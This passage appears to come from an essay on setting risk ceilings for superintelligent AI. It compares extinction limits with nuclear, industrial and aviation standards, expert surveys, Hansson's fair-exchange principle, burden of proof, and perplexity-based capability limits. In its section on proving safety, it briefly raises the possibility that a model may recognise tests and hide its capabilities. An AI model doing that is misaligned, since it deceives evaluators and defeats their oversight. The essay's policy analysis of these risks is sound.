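To keep the total risk from 35 releases under a 2% ceiling, each could carry only about 0.058%, or one in 1,700. Somebody would have to divide the 2% among the companies, much as governments divide a fishing quota among boats. If five companies each claimed the whole 2%, the total risk would be almost 10%. The ceiling also needs a time limit, since 2% per decade compounds to about 18% over a century.

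### What other industries tolerate

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a guideline of a one in 10,000 chance per reactor per year for serious damage to a reactor's core. With 95 reactors, that would allow about one such accident a century, and most would kill few people or none. Britain's safety regulator considers the risk of an industrial accident that could kill 50 or more people intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year.

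The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, estimates that about one commercial flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and offers this rate as "a very crude upper bound" for a risk that threatens the whole species. Russell has compared the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years.

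The table shows how many deaths each limit would allow on average if regulators applied it to the extinction of eight billion people.

| Source of the limit | Probability | Expected deaths if applied to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2% in total | 160 million |
| British limit for accidents killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1.6 million a year |
| American guideline for reactor core damage | 1 in 10,000 a year | 800,000 a year |
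| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million for one test | 24,000 |
| Price's aviation comparison | 1 in 10 million per flight | 800 per "flight" |
| Large asteroid | 1 in 100 million a year | 80 a year |

The nuclear and industrial limits are clearly too lax for extinction, because regulators set them for much smaller accidents. Aviation's figure is hard to apply to AI because a "flight" might correspond to a model's release, a training run or a single conversation, and the total risk would be very different for each.

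Safety regulators often lower the permitted frequency, F, as the number of possible deaths, N, goes up. One common method keeps F × N constant. Extending the British limit in this way gives

F = 0.01/N

or about one in 800 billion a year for eight billion deaths. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites is stricter about large accidents, with F = 0.001/N², which gives about one in 6 × 10²² a year. Regulators designed these rules for places like chemical plants, and the two results differ by a factor of about 80 billion. Other industries can therefore show that a risk is far too high, but they can't supply an exact ceiling for extinction.

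Current estimates of AI risk are far above most of these limits. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's answers between rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as skill at deception or weapons design, and it fell to 12% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would call 10% over five years "intolerable".

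Their definition of catastrophe counts either more than a million deaths or $100 billion of financial damage. A chance of 21.5% over five years is about 4.7% a year. Even if only one in 100 of these catastrophes killed a million people, the yearly chance of that many deaths would be about one in 2,100, more than twice the British limit for an accident that kills 50.

These figures may be too high. The experts rated only the risks they specialised in, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Saeri and colleagues also note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for catastrophes by 2030, though the tournaments defined a catastrophe more strictly, as about 800 million deaths.

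### When nobody can measure the probability

The most serious objection to a ceiling is that nobody can tell whether a system is below it. Engineers often estimate small risks by repeating a trial many times. To be 95% confident that a risk is below p, they need about 3/p trials without an accident. That means 150 comparable AI releases for a 2% ceiling and a million for Compton's limit. If the true risk were 2%, humanity would have about a 5% chance of surviving those 150 releases. A good record would also be weak evidence, since anyone alive to examine it would find that extinction had never happened, however high the risk had been.

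Expert judgement can be badly wrong too. Price describes how NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a Space Shuttle on each launch, while the engineers Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions. Price replies to the objection by saying that decision-makers often have to rely on rough and disputed probabilities, and that nobody had large trials to draw on for the shuttle either. This is true, but the shuttle's engineers had at least designed and tested the parts that worried them, whereas AI developers understand much less about why their systems behave as they do.

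Steigleder discusses a related argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, who thinks that risks mostly reflect people's ignorance. Suppose a toxin will make a quarter of the workers in a factory ill. Each worker either has the characteristics that make him vulnerable or doesn't, so the 25% describes what people know about the group, not a fact about him. If Perry is right, a risk ceiling limits what developers may do on the evidence they have, whereas a speed limit restricts a physical quantity. Ignorance then doesn't excuse developers for going ahead, because they might need better evidence before they may launch.

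A regulator would still have to decide whose estimate to use. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, while its superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, put it at about 0.4%. A 2% ceiling would forbid AI development on the first estimate and allow it on the second. But both estimates are more than 1,000 times Compton's limit. A very strict ceiling can therefore be easier to apply than a lenient one, because more of the experts who disagree about the size of the risk will agree that it exceeds the ceiling.

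The strictest ceilings have a different weakness in that they ignore benefits. An asteroid benefits nobody, but AI might help cure a woman with terminal cancer, so she might reasonably accept a much larger risk from it. A ceiling low enough to be fair to a newborn, who has more years to lose, could prevent that cure, and the woman could die without it, even if the public had approved the ceiling.

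### Hansson's fair-exchange principle

Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) takes benefits into account without adding them up across people. He starts from the presumption that nobody may expose another person to danger, but he allows exposure that is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A cyclist, for example, may have to share the road with lorries that bring her food, provided the traffic rules don't place most of the danger on cyclists.

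This standard is stricter than the Kaldor-Hicks test because each person exposed has to benefit, but it is easier to meet than a consent requirement because someone who stands to gain can't veto the whole system. It also allows the risks of ordinary life without relying on a somewhat arbitrary threshold.

Extinction would kill everyone, so AI developers could say that they already distribute this risk equally, but they could not say the same of the benefits. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts estimated an 18% chance of catastrophe from a category that covered concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits. They also rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for managing those risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose systems. Saeri and colleagues observe that vulnerability and responsibility are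 split in the same way in aviation and nuclear power, but that those industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to protect the public.

A simple calculation shows how much the distribution of benefits matters. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to the life of anyone who received its medicines, and that a person with L years left has a probability a of receiving them. The launch is to her advantage if the risk of extinction, x, satisfies

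(1 − x)(L + 20a) > L

which rearranges to

x < 20a/(L + 20a)

| Chance of receiving the medicines | Limit for the average person (40 years left) | Limit for a newborn (80 years left) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hansson's principle would not allow any added risk to a person who had no prospect of benefiting, even if she were the only such person. Developers would therefore have to guarantee access in every country before launch, and the guarantee would have to remain in force after a change of owner or government. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give all US citizens a stake in AI's economic growth. The fund would leave out about 96% of the people exposed to the risk, including the girl in Azerbaijan.

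A fair system would probably also give the people at risk a say in its rules. Developers now decide how much danger is acceptable, and they and their investors stand to gain most from accepting more of it. Independent inspectors with the power to stop a launch would help, as would a binding limit on developers' share of the gains.

What the principle allows depends on what counts as the "system". A developer could argue that AI is part of modern technology as a whole, which has already given most people longer and richer lives. Almost any new danger would then belong to an advantageous system. Hansson's defenders could reply that vaccines, tractors and electricity worked without superintelligence, so people owe the developers of superintelligence nothing for those benefits. That seems right, but it means Hansson's defenders have to judge each dangerous activity largely on its own merits.

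The lottery that kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 more years is a harder case. It would be a bad bargain for a newborn, but if everyone had 40 years left, it would treat them all equally beforehand and raise each person's life expectancy slightly, to about 43 years. It would then seem to satisfy Hansson's principle, if advantage means better prospects. The principle therefore also needs a ceiling, or some other limit on how much anyone may gamble with a person's life.

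### Who has to prove what

If nobody can measure the risk well, the result may depend on who has to produce the evidence. Price argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

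The reasoning can be put as a formula. Let A be the cost of an unnecessary precaution, B the cost of ignoring a real danger, and p the probability that the danger is real. The precaution is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)A, or p > A/(A + B)

If ignoring a real danger would be nine times as bad as taking a needless precaution, the precaution is justified only when the probability of danger, p, exceeds 10%. If it would be 999 times as bad, p only has to exceed 0.1%.

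Critics reply that anyone could then stop any project by imagining a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts this objection for tiny probabilities, but points out that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. His principle also concerns which dangers deserve attention, whereas Häggström goes further and requires developers to prove safety before a launch.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows why that step matters. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Their managers at first recommended a delay. A NASA official asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The managers then overruled the engineers, and seven people died. The engineers had evidence of danger but couldn't prove that the shuttle would explode. If NASA had demanded proof that the seals would hold, the same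 evidence would have stopped the launch.

AI developers would find such proof hard to provide. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The highest rating in any area became the model's overall rating and determined what the company could do with it. Häggström objects that no tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that a model clever enough to recognise a test may hide what it can do.

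Some developers acknowledge the gap. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

The main objection to a burden of proof that nobody can meet is that it amounts to a ban. But the ban would end once researchers found a convincing way to demonstrate safety, and companies would have a strong reason to pay for that research. The harm from waiting would fall on people who are already ill.

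### Whether a safer route exists

Even a low risk is hard to justify if people could have the same benefit more safely. A surgeon shouldn't perform a dangerous operation when a pill works as well. Developers might therefore have to show that narrower systems, such as ones built only for medical research, could not provide most of the benefits they promise from superintelligence.

A slower route may not benefit everyone equally. Suppose launching now carries a 10% risk of extinction, waiting ten years reduces it to 2%, and a successful launch adds 20 years of life in either case. The newborn can expect about 98 years of life if developers wait and 90 if they don't. The woman with cancer can expect about 18 more years from an immediate launch but only half a year if they wait, because she would die before the launch.

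Developers may also claim that they have no safer option because their rivals will go ahead regardless. This may excuse one company for continuing if stopping would achieve nothing. But it can't justify what the companies do as a group, because each would be citing a danger that the others create. The same argument is also a reason for them to support common rules.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such rules in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman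 and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of pᵢ at each of n points in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct word a one in ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Every lab can calculate perplexity on the same text, so it is much easier to check than a probability of extinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing OpenAI's scores would show competitors where the company stood, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

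However, perplexity doesn't measure danger. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published its scores and offered to work on shared measures, but thinks perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and completing tasks. A lab that had reached a limit on perplexity could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

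Ivanov estimates the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among reasoning models with published weights, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best such models overall. A cap on perplexity might therefore slow progress by only about half, though Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for the leading closed models.

According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman also don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh if labs have to demonstrate safeguards before each step. But a limit that keeps rising doesn't cap the total risk, because the series of steps could end in extinction even if each step were acceptable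 by itself.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called the same day for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. This gives researchers a little more time to find problems, but it doesn't set a threshold for how serious a problem would have to be to stop the work.

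Governments have not filled the gap. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to establishing a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. But it contains no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Two companies could therefore get the same alarming result on the same test, and one could stop while the other launched. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a common limit in the declaration would not have covered them.
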